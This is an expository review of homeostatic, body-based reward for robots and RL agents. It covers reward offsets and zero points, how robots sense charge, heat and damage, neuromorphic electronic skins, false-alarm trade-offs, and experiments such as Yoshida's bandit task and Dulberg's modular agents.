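Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. A robot that loses 1 point per step when its battery is low and gets 0 otherwise should behave exactly like one that gets 0 when its battery is low and 1 otherwise, even though the first seems to live with pain and the second with pleasure.

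As with the robot at the pond, this changes if the robot's actions can end its life. A life of T steps gains only:

c (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This is larger for longer lives when c is positive, and more negative for longer lives when c is negative. Suppose the robot can work carefully for ever and earn 0.1 per step, or work recklessly for 0.5 per step and break down after 50 steps. With γ at 0.99, the totals are:

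| Added to every reward | Careful | Reckless | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −90 | −19.8 | Reckless |
| 0 | 10 | 19.8 | Reckless |
| +1 | 110 | 59.3 | Careful |

Adding a constant reward of more than about 0.16 per step makes careful work the better choice if the reward stops when the robot breaks. If the broken robot keeps receiving it, both totals rise equally and recklessness stays ahead by 9.8 points. The better choice therefore depends on how the reward per step before the robot breaks compares with the reward per step afterward.

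In Petrowski and Gašić's experiment, every agent lived for the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every reward could change how well the agents learned but not which policy was best. The best chronic agent in the top row of their results received about 0 on the food square and −0.7 everywhere else. They compare this negative well-being, relieved only by food, with addiction. Yet adding 0.7 to every reward would make this agent's well-being positive without changing its best policy.

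### Where zero lies

The zero point of the reward can be set in several places, which suit different purposes. Homeostatic reward is zero when the body's condition isn't changing. Relief is then positive even for a badly damaged robot, but an injury that stays the same carries no ongoing penalty. A plain penalty for drive is zero at the set point, so every deviation is painful for as long as it lasts, and relief reduces the pain without producing pleasure.

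Zero can also be whatever the learner expected. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the *prediction error*, which is how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If a designer adds c to every reward in an endless life, each value eventually rises by c / (1 − γ), and the changes cancel out in the error δ. The designer therefore can't shift the error's zero point for long. The error is useful for learning but measures the body's condition poorly, because a fully predictable injury produces no error. An aspiration level avoids that problem, but someone has to choose it. Most of the best agents in Petrowski and Gašić's bottom row had an aspiration level close to the full value of food, so even success barely counted as good.

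For a robot that can destroy itself, the zero point with the clearest effect on behaviour is the value of what follows the end of its life. The robot will try to cut short any future worth less than that value. A designer can put zero elsewhere for convenience, but still has to check which futures fall below the value of ending.

### One number or separate channels

A single signed number is enough to rank actions as long as the trade-off between harm and benefit is fixed. If a reward of 100 always outweighs a punishment of 90 by 10, the robot loses nothing by treating the two together as a reward of 10.

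The trade-off between work and damage may change. Suppose one way of carrying pans earns 10 points for work and loses 2 for damage, and a gentler way earns 7 and loses 0.5. The totals are 8 and 6.5, so the robot uses the rougher way. If spare parts become scarce and the owner triples the weight on damage, the totals become 4 and 5.5. A robot that has stored work and damage separately can switch to the gentler way immediately, while one that has stored only the totals has to learn again. Separate records also make it possible to set a limit on damage, which a weighted sum can't express. The robot may still need to learn, because the best method under the new weights may be one it has never tried.

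Some experimental evidence supports separate channels for pain and pleasure. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe a maze-solving program by Balkenius and Winberg with a module that learned only which actions led to punishment and suppressed them. The program solved mazes in fewer steps, but its modules also used different descriptions of the maze, so the separation may not have been the only cause of the improvement. Lowe and Ziemke kept separate estimates of reward and punishment and let expected punishment inhibit the pursuit of reward.

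Neuroscience evidence suggests that reward and punishment involve partly different brain areas. In one study of people learning a motor skill, reward improved learning, while punishment made them react faster without helping them learn. Another study found that punishment did help with learning associations. These results suggest that animals benefit from separate systems, but a robot has different hardware and may not.

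Much of the difference between pain and pleasure can be handled outside the reward. The robot's state can include a weakened hand, so that the robot learns to lift differently while injured. It can pull away from a hot pan by reflex, and stay at the dock because of a temporary boost to its motivation to charge. The reward still has to make damage worth avoiding and repair worth seeking. Even with separate channels for pain and pleasure, the robot has to compare them whenever useful work causes damage, and its designer has to decide how much damage the work is worth.

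## What a robot can measure about its own condition

To weigh damage against useful work, a robot needs a number for the damage, which it has to estimate. Its sensors measure voltage, current, temperature, force and movement, and software infers charge, wear and injury from those readings. The reward function then uses each estimate as if it were correct.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews how *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state, could guide artificial agents. The review describes how internal variables v, such as energy, heat and strain on the motors, change from one step to the next:

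v′ = f(v, a, s) + ε

Here v′ is the next value, a is the robot's action and s is the state of the outside world. The last term, ε, can stand for random variation in the body or for errors in estimating it, and a reward function should treat these differently. The robot should lose points if its battery really loses charge, even through bad luck, but its score shouldn't change when only the estimate does.

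### Battery charge and motor heat

One way to estimate a battery's charge is to add up the current flowing in and out. Suppose the kitchen robot's battery held 10 ampere-hours when new, and age has cut this to 8. After the robot uses 5 ampere-hours, a counter that still assumes 10 shows 50 per cent, but the battery is at 37.5 per cent. By the time the counter shows 20 per cent, the battery is flat. Errors in the current sensor also accumulate, so an error of 0.05 amperes becomes 1.2 ampere-hours after a day.

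The other common method of estimating charge uses voltage, which falls as a battery empties. But in some lithium batteries, voltage hardly changes over most of the charge range. It also sags while the motors draw current and then recovers, so a robot whose reward relied on voltage alone would lose reward when it lifted a pan and regain it when it put the pan down.

Most battery systems therefore count current and correct the count when the battery is full or has been resting. The correction can distort the reward. With the homeostatic formula from earlier (n = 4, m = 2), lowering the charge estimate from 50 to 37.5 per cent raises the drive from 0.25 to 0.39, so the robot loses 0.14 points. If the correction comes during a rest, the robot is penalised for resting, although the error built up over months of use.

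Motor temperature is difficult to measure where it matters most. Excess heat mainly threatens the insulation on the copper windings inside the motor, but the temperature sensor may be on the casing, which warms up later. Software can estimate the windings' temperature from the current, since doubling the current quadruples the heat produced. But it also has to assume how fast the heat escapes, and a motor beside a hot oven or under a tea towel cools more slowly than one in an open hallway. Measuring the windings' electrical resistance avoids this assumption, because copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, but it requires precise measurements of voltage and current.

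### Torque and acceleration

Many robots estimate the torque at a joint from the motor's current, although friction in the gears hides small forces. Others measure it with strain gauges in the joint. To detect a collision, the software calculates the torque that the arm's own weight, movement and load should produce, subtracts it from the measured or estimated torque, and attributes the remainder to contact.

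The result is accurate only if the expected load is accurate. If the robot lifts a pan holding two litres of water but its software assumes the pan is empty, the water adds almost 10 newton-metres of unexpected torque at a joint half a metre away. Someone pushing down on the hand with 20 newtons of force would produce about the same reading.

An accelerometer can give some warning of a fall, because its reading drops to nearly zero while the robot is falling freely. A fall of 80 centimetres takes 0.4 seconds, which may be long enough to fold in an arm. The reading jumps on impact, but the size of the jump depends on the floor and the sensor's position. The reading can also jump when the robot drives over a door sill undamaged, and it may not jump at all when a closing lift door slowly crushes an arm.

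### A skin that sends pulses

Researchers at City University of Hong Kong have built an electronic skin for robots that handles some dangerous contacts without the central computer. Pressing on the skin produces electrical pulses, which become more frequent as the pressure rises, according to BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* The skin combines the pulses from its sensors into one channel. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from the university, gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. The Debrief reports that several touches at once can confuse the system.

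The robot's electronic skin sends signals from gentle contact to the central processor. When the pressure crosses a preset threshold, the skin instead sends a high-voltage pulse straight to the motors and the robot pulls away, as Mint's *Robots that feel pain?* explains. Pressure that lasts too long can also trigger this reflex, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025).

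Each sensor also sends a small pulse at intervals to show that it is working. If something cuts or tears the skin there, the pulse stops, which shows where the damage is. The skin consists of magnetic modules, so the owner can replace a damaged one within seconds.

The regular pulse lets a robot tell an untouched sensor from one with a broken wire. In simpler pressure sensors, both can give a reading of zero. But The Debrief puts the interval between pulses at 75 to 150 seconds, so a robot might carry on for two minutes before it detected a tear. The system might also miss a loose wire that loses contact only when the elbow bends.

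BGR reports that the skin uses 2.5 milliwatts when idle and 5.6 in heavy contact, compared with 118 for other skins. A robot's motors can use tens or hundreds of watts, so the saving would matter mainly for a robot covered in such skin.

Bypassing the processor makes the reflex faster, but the robot can't learn from the reflex unless its learning program also receives a copy of the pain signal. Suppose the program commands the hand to keep reaching towards a needle, and the reflex pulls the hand back. Without the pain signal, the program would record that it reached for a needle and nothing bad happened.

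### Ten thousand sensors in one skin

Most robotic skins read their sensors one after another. If each reading took 10 microseconds, reading 10,000 sensors would take a tenth of a second. *Large-scale iontronic skins with neural-hierarchical processing architecture* describes a skin with more than 10,000 sensors that uses different signal frequencies to identify positions, so the electronics can read many sensors at once. The skin can distinguish details 0.8 millimetres apart and changes 10.6 milliseconds apart.

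*Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (Łysoń, 2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine CHIP, describes tests of this skin on a robotic hand. To detect danger, the system measured the force of a contact, how concentrated it was, and how quickly the pattern of pressure changed. The hand loosened its grip on a spiny chestnut and withdrew from a needle before the point pierced the skin. When the researchers switched off the protective response, the hand kept moving and the needle damaged some of the sensors. This comparison is good evidence that the response prevented damage in that test, but Łysoń points out that the demonstrations don't show it would be reliable in everyday work.

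Fine resolution matters because a sharp point can do damage with very little force. A needle pressing with 0.1 newtons on a sensor one centimetre square produces an average pressure of 1 kilopascal, which is less than the pressure of many gentle touches. On a sensor 0.8 millimetres square, the same needle produces about 156 kilopascals.

The system took about 23 milliseconds to measure and interpret a contact. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 23 millimetres in that time, before its motors begin to stop it, so the reflex would be too late for many fast collisions.

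Covering a whole robot this finely would be much harder. A humanoid with 1.5 square metres of surface would need over two million sensors at a spacing of 0.8 millimetres, and Łysoń reports that the circuits are still fairly bulky. *System-Level Integration and Multimodal Signal Acquisition in Electronic Skin* (2026), a review, lists uniformity over large areas and better calibration as goals for future work. Without uniformity, the robot could lose more points for a bump on its elbow than for the same bump on its shoulder.

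### Wear without symptoms

Wear may not change any reading until something breaks. A crack in a metal bracket can grow over thousands of lifts while the arm moves normally. Worn gears sometimes vibrate more or need more current to turn, but cold, stiff grease in a joint can have the same effects.

Engineers often estimate wear from use instead. A standard formula for ball bearings gives the number of turns, in millions, that 90 per cent of a batch should survive:

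L = (C/P)³

Doubling the load on a bearing cuts its expected life to an eighth. A designer could therefore take off points for every turn in proportion to the cube of the load. If the robot moved a stack of plates in one trip, with twice the usual load on the bearing, it would lose 8 points, whereas two trips with the usual load would lose it 2. The robot could learn to make two trips even if it had never broken a bearing.

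This penalty depends on how the robot has used the bearing, which may not match the bearing's actual condition. One in ten bearings is expected to fail earlier, and dirt or poor lubrication shortens their lives further. A robot in a dusty workshop would lose the same number of points per turn as one in a clean kitchen, even though its bearings would wear out much sooner.

### Where to put the pain threshold

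The hand withdrew before the needle pierced it, so it was responding to predicted damage. A pain threshold is a simple prediction of the same kind, that pressure above some level is likely to cause harm. The right level depends on what is pressing, on what part of the robot, and for what purpose.

*A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a sensor for artificial hands that begins to signal pain at 12.8 kilopascals, roughly the pressure of a 130-gram weight on a square centimetre of fingertip. Its designers chose this threshold because the sensor's current starts to behave differently there, but that change doesn't show that anything is about to break. *Transduction Mechanisms, Micro-Structuring Techniques, and Applications of Electronic Skin Pressure Sensors* associates gentle touch with pressures below 10 kilopascals and handling objects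 with pressures up to 100. A kitchen robot with a pain threshold of 12.8 kilopascals could therefore register pain whenever it gripped a heavy pan.

A single threshold may also not suit the same robot every day. *Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS) with Noxious Stimuli Warning, Damage Localization* describes a system modeled on human skin, whose pressure threshold drops after an injury. A lower threshold could protect a robot's weakened hand. But the same grip would then bring a penalty that it didn't bring the day before, so the learner's state has to include the injury, or the change will appear random.

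A robot can also look for unusual patterns of contact. *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* uses this method, called anomaly detection, to represent touch, pain and damage. Anomaly detection can pick up patterns that a pressure limit would miss, but unusual contact isn't always harmful. A robot that had handled only smooth plates might classify contact with a scouring pad as damage.

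### When the sensor breaks too

An accident that damages a robot's hand may also destroy the sensors in it. Suppose the drive includes pressure on the hand, and a falling pan breaks the pressure sensor. If the broken sensor's reading drops to zero, the drive falls and the robot is rewarded for the accident. The designer can prevent this by treating a missing signal as severe damage, but then a loose wire brings the same penalty as a crushed hand.

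Spare sensors help a robot keep sensing after damage. *Sharpness recognition based on synergy between bio-inspired nociceptors and tactile mechanoreceptors* reports that a system with artificial touch and pain receptors could still recognise sharpness with acceptable accuracy when several of its sensing points were damaged. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes a robotic arm that processes pain signals in its skin, using materials that can repair themselves. Its designers wanted to avoid relying on a central processor, partly to make the system less vulnerable to a single fault. Neither approach helps much if one accident destroys the whole hand.

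Soft sensors can also become inaccurate without breaking. *Facile patterning of hierarchical ionic microstructures for a pressure-sensitive ionic capacitive interface* identifies two persistent problems, slow signal drift and hysteresis, in which the reading depends partly on earlier pressure. If drift slowly raises a pressure reading over an afternoon, a homeostatic reward penalizes the robot throughout, whatever it does.

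### False alarms that outweigh real damage

Most contacts in a kitchen do no damage, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Łysoń warns that rough objects could keep interrupting a robot with false alarms if its skin is too sensitive.

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 contacts a week while scouring pans and another 10,000 while handling glasses. Scouring never damages its skin, but ten of the contacts with glasses are with chipped edges that cut it. The skin detects 90 per cent of cuts. It also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless contacts with rough pans and 0.1 per cent of those with smooth glasses. If each alarm costs one point, the weekly totals are about:

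| Job | Real cuts | Cuts detected | False alarms | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouring pans | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Handling glasses | 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Only 9 of the 119 alarms are real. The robot loses over five times as many points for scouring, which is harmless, as for handling glasses, which does all the damage. If the two jobs are otherwise equally rewarding, it will learn to choose the glasses. The reflex can make this worse if it affects where the robot goes. A kitchen robot like the one Matsunaga and colleagues built, which temporarily avoids places where it has collided with something, might stay away from the sink after each false alarm.

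Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help. If false alarms fell to a tenth but the robot detected only half of the cuts, it would lose 10 points for scouring and 6 for glasses. It would still choose the glasses, and it would miss five cuts instead of one.

A homeostatic reward can do much better if the signal lasts as long as the damage. Suppose an alarm raises the drive by 1, and a false alarm clears on the next step. The robot loses a point and then gets it back, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the net loss is 0.01. With a real cut, the robot loses a full point and gets most of it back only if the repair comes soon. Before any repairs, the robot would then lose about 1 point a week from scouring and about 9 from glasses. This doesn't work with pressure alone, because the pressure stops when the hand pulls away, whether or not the skin is cut. It would work better with the Hong Kong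 skin's regular pulse, which stays off until someone replaces the module.

### Signals that arrive late

The missing pulse could therefore be a better basis for reward than the pain threshold, but it might arrive up to 150 seconds after the damage. By then, a robot that tore its skin on a cupboard hinge may be drying a bowl. If the robot takes one step per second and its discount factor is 0.99, a one-point penalty that arrives 150 steps after the tear counts for only 0.22 points against the movement that caused it, but for nearly the full point against drying the bowl.

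With enough experience, the robot would learn that drying bowls is usually harmless and that touching the hinge often leads to a penalty. But serious damage is rare, so it may have only one or two examples to learn from. The designer could shorten the interval between pulses, which would use more power and data. The designer could also have the robot record the last few minutes and apply the penalty to the contact that pressed hardest on the torn module. That contact would usually be the cause, though a sharp hinge can cut without pressing hard.

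### The same body in different places

In Candia-Rivera's formula, the outside world s affects the body's next condition. This is compatible with a bodily reward, because a hot oven, for example, changes the body itself by heating the motors. The environment causes a problem when it changes the reading, or what the reading means, without a corresponding change in the body.

*High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robotic arm that moves when the voltage from a heat sensor exceeds a threshold. The voltage comes from the temperature difference between the sensor's two ends. If the cool end is at room temperature, a pan at 80°C produces a difference of 60 degrees in a room at 20°C but only 40 in a room at 40°C. Unless the electronics correct for this, an arm whose threshold was set in the cool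 room might not move in response to the same pan in the hot one.

Batteries pose a similar problem because they deliver less of their charge in the cold. If a cold store reduced the usable charge by a quarter, a charge counter calibrated in a warm kitchen would still show 25 per cent when the robot ran out of power. The robot would need a new rule for calculating charge from current, but it could keep its rule for turning charge into reward.

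Manufacturers can work out some of these corrections in advance. For example, they can test a battery at many temperatures and derive one correction that works anywhere the temperature is within the tested range, as long as the robot can measure it.

Contact is harder to correct for because its meaning depends on the job. In the scouring example, if there were ten times as many chipped glasses, the two jobs would incur the same penalty, about 100 points each, with no change to the robot or its reward function. With even more chipped glasses, the false alarms would no longer make the robot learn the opposite of what it should. The designer of a contact penalty therefore needs to know roughly how common chipped glasses are in the house.

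## What agents and robots have learned from bodily reward

Most experiments with bodily reward avoid these measurement problems by simulating the body. A program stores the agent's battery charge as a number and passes it to the learner without error. Such experiments can test what an agent learns from a bodily reward, but not whether a real robot could compute that reward accurately.

### Finding food and avoiding poison

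Yoshida tested a reward based on the chance of survival in one of the simplest worlds, a 3-by-3 grid. The agent's battery lost 1 unit per step and food added 5, so the agent had to eat about once every five steps. It had to learn which object was food and which was poison by eating them. Whenever it ate one, that object reappeared at a random position. Food was usually about two moves away, so the agent could easily stay alive once it knew what to eat.

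In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida used the same approach in several environments, including some that the agent perceived through images. The agents again learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable. Images make learning harder, because the agent has to discover what food looks like and is rewarded only for the effect of eating it. But the designer can keep the same reward, because it depends only on the agent's condition.

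Other researchers have made the simulated body more realistic. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) operated in continuous time and space, and had to learn where its world ended and where the resources were. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains foraging strategies* (2023), Arikawa, Yoshida and colleagues studied agents that needed a balance of nutrients, since too much or too little of a nutrient can harm an animal.

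### Learning to move

An agent on a grid can move with a single action, but a legged robot has to coordinate many motors from moment to moment. Designers usually reward such a robot for distance covered or something similar. In their 2021 comparison of homeostatic rewards, Yoshida and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent only for changes in its internal condition. The agent, which controlled its body directly, still learned to move because it couldn't satisfy its needs otherwise.

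Earlier studies had covered only small problems, so Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) worked on scaling the method up to richer sensory input in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*. By 2024, their agents were combining camera images with other senses and continuous control of the body. In a later review, Yoshida and colleagues describe whole-body movement in these simulations as a side effect of controlling internal states.

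Rewarding a robot for distance encourages it to keep walking even when there is nowhere useful to go. A homeostatic reward should let it stop once it has eaten, and should work with wheels as well as legs. Yoshida and colleagues explain this by saying that the complexity of the reward is "outsourced" to the interaction between body and environment. The designer writes a short rule about energy, and the robot's body and surroundings determine which movements satisfy it.

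In a simulation, however, the designer also has to decide what counts as food, how much energy it supplies and how much energy a step uses, whereas physics would determine these for a real robot. Part of the work of specifying the task has therefore moved from the reward into the simulator.

### Food that changes place

An agent that has learned to survive in one environment can still be helpless when something in it changes. Yoshida (2025) tested this in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* with a *bandit task*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that have uncertain rewards.

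On each step, the agent could try one of three arms or rest. One arm held food and delivered it with probability 0.9. The food moved with probability 0.01 per step, or about 20 times in the longest possible run of 2,000 steps. The agent's energy had a set point of 0, fell by 0.05 on every step and rose by 0.12 when the agent ate. The agent died if its energy reached 1 or −1.

The reward was 100 times the fall in drive, with drive equal to the square of the energy. At an energy of −0.5, the agent gained 6.5 points if it ate and lost 5.25 if it got nothing. Yoshida also subtracted a small penalty for every action except resting, to make the behaviour easier to see.

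An agent that started at its set point and found no food would starve in 20 steps. One that always chose the right arm would die of overeating after about 17 steps. To stay balanced, an agent had to eat on about 42 per cent of steps, which meant choosing the right arm a little less than half the time and resting otherwise. Choosing arms at random would have fed it on only 30 per cent of steps.

During tests, Yoshida froze the connections in the agent's neural network, so it could no longer learn in the usual way. But the network was recurrent, meaning that some of its activity carried over from one step to the next and served as a short-term memory. The agent could therefore adapt by remembering what had just happened. Researchers call this ability *meta-reinforcement learning*, or learning to learn. Over 20 trials, the results depended on what the network received:

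| Input on each step | Result |
|---|---|
| Current energy | Survived only when the food happened to stay in one arm |
| Current energy and last action | Survived longer |
| Last four energy readings and last action | Did better still |
| Current energy, last action and last reward | Quickly learned to survive for the full 2,000 steps |

The last action matters because the agent chooses partly at random. If it sees only its energy, it can tell that it has eaten but not which arm the food came from. The last reward saves the agent from having to work out from its energy readings whether things improved. An agent with only a homeostatic reward can still work this out by comparing two readings, which probably explains why four readings worked better than one.

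The agent also needs memory. While resting, it has to remember which arm had the food. It also has to count its failures, or it will give up on an arm too early or too late. Even the arm with the food gives nothing a tenth of the time, so one failure is poor evidence that the food has moved. After a meal, the chance that it has moved is about 9 per cent if the agent fails once, 53 per cent if it fails twice in a row and 92 per cent if it fails three times.

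The version that saw only its energy seems to have had the same memory as the others. If so, the experiment shows the value of knowing the last action but doesn't test memory separately.

This is better evidence of adaptability than the grid experiments, because the trained agent could find food again without retraining. But it had met similar changes throughout training. A kitchen robot trained in hundreds of houses might likewise learn how to look for its dock in a new house, but still fail if it has to open a cupboard to reach it.

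### One learner or one per need

The bandit agent had one need. When an agent has several, its designer can combine them into a single reward or give each need its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared these designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner, and could see only the nine squares around it. Its internal level of each resource started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. One step at the richest point of a resource made up for about 40 steps of depletion. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

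The first design used one neural network, rewarded for any fall in a drive that combined all four needs. The second used four smaller networks with the same total number of parameters. Each received reward for one need and estimated the value of every action for that need. For each action, the agent added the four estimates, and it took the action with the highest total.

The single network did well only if it first spent thousands of steps acting partly at random, while the four networks did as well or better with almost no random actions. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the agent pursues one need, it also explores in ways that help it meet the others. When thirst is strongest, for example, the agent goes to the water, and the network responsible for food learns about places it would not have led the agent to.

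From halfway through another test, the researchers held one need at 20, far above its set point. The agent with four networks kept its other three needs stable, but the agent with a single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The drive formula is probably responsible for much of this result, which Dulberg and colleagues treat as a benefit of separate learners. They used n = 4 and m = 2, so a large deviation in one need shrinks the reward for relieving another. Before the change, relieving a deviation of 1 in an otherwise healthy agent earned 1 point. With another need stuck 15 units from its set point, the same relief earned only about 0.002 points. The best behaviour for the other three needs hardly changes, but a network trained on much larger rewards may no longer detect the difference between good and bad actions. The separate networks avoided this problem because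 each need had its own drive. They also received the same unfamiliar reading of 20, so the reading alone doesn't explain the failure.

A kitchen robot could have this problem if it had an unrepaired injury. If a jammed joint added a permanent deviation of 1, charging a half-empty battery by 0.1 would earn 0.018 points instead of 0.09, so the robot would have less reason to charge when it was damaged. Adding up a separate drive for each need avoids this, but the robot then loses the benefits of competition between needs.

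In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the same researchers tested more environments and again found that agents with separate learners explored without being told to and coped better when the environment changed. The advantage also held as the number of needs grew. This is encouraging for robots, because a real body has many parts that can overheat or wear out.

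### Fighting and building shelters

Agents have learned the widest range of skills in Crafter, a survival game with randomly generated worlds of forests, lakes, mountains and caves. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, an agent trained only on homeostatic reward learned to gather food and water, attack enemies and build shelters, although it was not rewarded directly for any of these actions.

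Attacking enemies and building shelters are much more complex than walking to a food square. Since the game generates new worlds, the agent can't succeed by memorising one map. This result is probably the best evidence so far that a simple bodily reward can produce complicated behaviour.

Crafter is a survival game, so its rules connect many skills to the player's physical condition. That connection is missing in most kitchens, where washing a plate doesn't recharge a robot's battery. How much an agent learns from a bodily reward therefore depends on how many skills it needs to survive in its environment.

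### Charge and heat on a physical robot

Robots that manage their own battery charge are much older than these simulations. As Yoshida recounts, Walter built simple robots that could explore a room and recharge themselves at a station. Ogata and Sugino later built a robot that monitored signals such as its battery level and motor temperature, and learned to avoid whatever worsened them. Doya and Uchibe's "Cyber Rodents" recharged by touching battery packs.

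Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, tested a small physical robot that had to balance charge against heat as it drove around an arena of about 2.2 by 1.1 metres. Its charge and temperature were simulated and depended on the light it sensed. The researchers simulated them partly because the robot might have lost its data if its battery had really run flat.

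Instead of learning from reward, the robot stored which colour of light coincided with a rise in charge or temperature as it explored. To decide what it needed, it ran a small simulation of a flock moving between two points, one for each need. How strongly each point pulled the flock depended on the robot's condition. For comparison, the researchers replaced the flock with fixed thresholds, so that the robot looked for the charger, for example, whenever its charge fell below 2.5.

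In the harder test, the same lamp charged and heated the robot. Charge rose by 0.3 at a time under the lamp and fell by 0.1 elsewhere, while temperature rose by 1.3 and fell by 0.8. If the rising and falling rates never applied together, the robot had to spend at least 25 per cent of its time under the lamp to stay charged, but no more than about 38 per cent to avoid getting steadily hotter. The robot failed in 1 of 13 runs with the flock and in 6 of 13 with thresholds. The difference in survival times was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the size of the difference is uncertain with so few runs.

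An easier test had separate lamps for charging and warming, and the robot had to keep warm without letting its battery run out. Stovold and colleagues report that the flock again did better, over six runs with each method. The published table shows the opposite, apparently because the column headings are swapped.

An association such as "blue means charge" may hold in only one arena. The researchers switched off learning during the tests, so they didn't test whether the robot could adapt to a new arrangement of lamps by itself.

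Yoshida and two colleagues applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to a physical robot in a 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*. The later review by Yoshida and colleagues cites it as evidence that the approach can work in real-world systems. How much it shows about bodily reward depends on which needs came from the robot's own hardware, which the review doesn't specify. A robot with a simulated battery only has to cope with real movement. If it loses reward when its actual battery runs down, it also has to cope with voltage sag and faulty charge estimates.

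### Did the same reward work everywhere?

These experiments share an idea but use different reward functions. Yoshida's early agents received the logarithm of a survival probability as reward, the bandit agent received a fall in squared energy, and Dulberg's agents received a fall in a drive with different exponents. The needs and set points also differed. The experiments show that designers can write a successful bodily reward for many environments, but they do not show that one such reward works in all of them.

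Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used one homeostatic formula in two simulated puzzles. In both, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, then reach a goal in the first puzzle or pick up a ball in the second. The agent had three non-bodily needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need grew over time, and the agent earned reward for relieving it as well as for solving the puzzle. When the needs grew slowly, the agent solved the puzzle in all 20 training runs of each. With only the reward for solving the puzzle, it succeeded in 11 of 20 runs of the first.

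The agent's needs also signalled that keys and doors were important. When Metoyer controlled for this, the homeostatic reward gave no exploration benefit, which weakens the apparent success as evidence for a general reward. Between tasks, Metoyer also had to redefine which events relieved the needs, although the reward formula stayed the same. In the first task, picking up any object relieved the need to grasp, and even closing a door relieved the need to open. In the second, only picking up a key and opening the locked door relieved them.

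A real body avoids some of this work, because a battery charges when current flows into it, even if the designer is wrong about what a dock looks like. Stovold and colleagues used a simulated body, which they changed between tests. When their robot kept failing the harder test within two and a half minutes, they made the body heat up more slowly and cool down faster. That was reasonable in an experiment about decision-making, but nobody can do the same for a robot whose motors overheat in a new warehouse.

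Nearly all of the agents also needed new training for each kind of environment. This limits the reward's practical benefit, though it doesn't count against the reward itself. An owner who moves a robot to another building will care more about how often its battery runs out while it learns the new layout than about whether its reward had to be rewritten.

The learning settings may need adjusting too. Dulberg and colleagues' single learner did best with a discount factor of 0.5, which they used throughout. With that setting, a reward ten steps away keeps only about 0.1 per cent of its value. The setting worked on their small grid, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to cross a warehouse to charge.

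Researchers could directly test how general a bodily reward is by having one physical robot learn in several quite different buildings with the same reward, then comparing it with a robot whose reward they had tuned for each building. The experiments so far make it plausible that the first robot would learn to stay charged in every building, but they give little indication of how much worse it would do than the second.

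Nearly everything the agents learned also served survival. They acquired skills that nobody had rewarded directly, such as walking and building, but only as means to food, water or safety. Some researchers instead let bodily signals influence learning about another task. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a low battery and time pressure increase a penalty that discourages wasteful behaviour while the agent learns to navigate. The signal is the weighted sum:

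M = ξ₁ (1 − battery) + ξ₂ (time)

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ by experiment, and time pressure comes from the mission, not the body. A designer would therefore have to reconsider at least part of this formula for a new job.

Pain has received much less attention than hunger. Most of the agents regulated energy, water or temperature, which change gradually and recover after a meal or a rest. Poison and the enemies in Crafter are closer to injury, but food doesn't repair a robot's broken wrist. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* reports that even researchers who propose using a robot's internal condition to guide its decisions have left for later the study of how bodily damage changes an agent's attention and planning.

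### Can curiosity come from hunger?

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose that homeostasis is a general extrinsic motivation from which intrinsic ones, such as curiosity, can develop. They object that researchers usually build curiosity in by hand, for instance by deciding that novelty is good. In their view, a living thing's interest in new things could grow out of its need to stay alive.

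Horibe and Yoshida base their argument on a similarity between homeostatic agents and agents that learn to learn. Agents that learn to learn typically receive an observation of the world, their last action and their last reward, and have a recurrent network to remember them. A homeostatic agent can sense the world, its own movements and its internal condition. Since its reward depends only on changes in that condition, it can work out the reward from what it senses. Horibe and Yoshida therefore expect that adding a recurrent network may be enough for it to learn how to learn.

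In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents of this kind behaved as if they were planning with a model of their environment, although nobody had trained them to build one. Horibe and Yoshida call this an *implicit world model* and suggest that an agent trained only to stay alive could also develop one and use it to explore.

The 2024 paper contains no experiment, but the bandit study tested the first step a year later. Agents with a homeostatic reward, memory and knowledge of their last action learned to search for food after it moved, which supports the claim that exploration can develop without a separate reward for it. Dulberg and colleagues' results also support this claim, though in their study exploration came from competition between needs rather than from learning how to learn.

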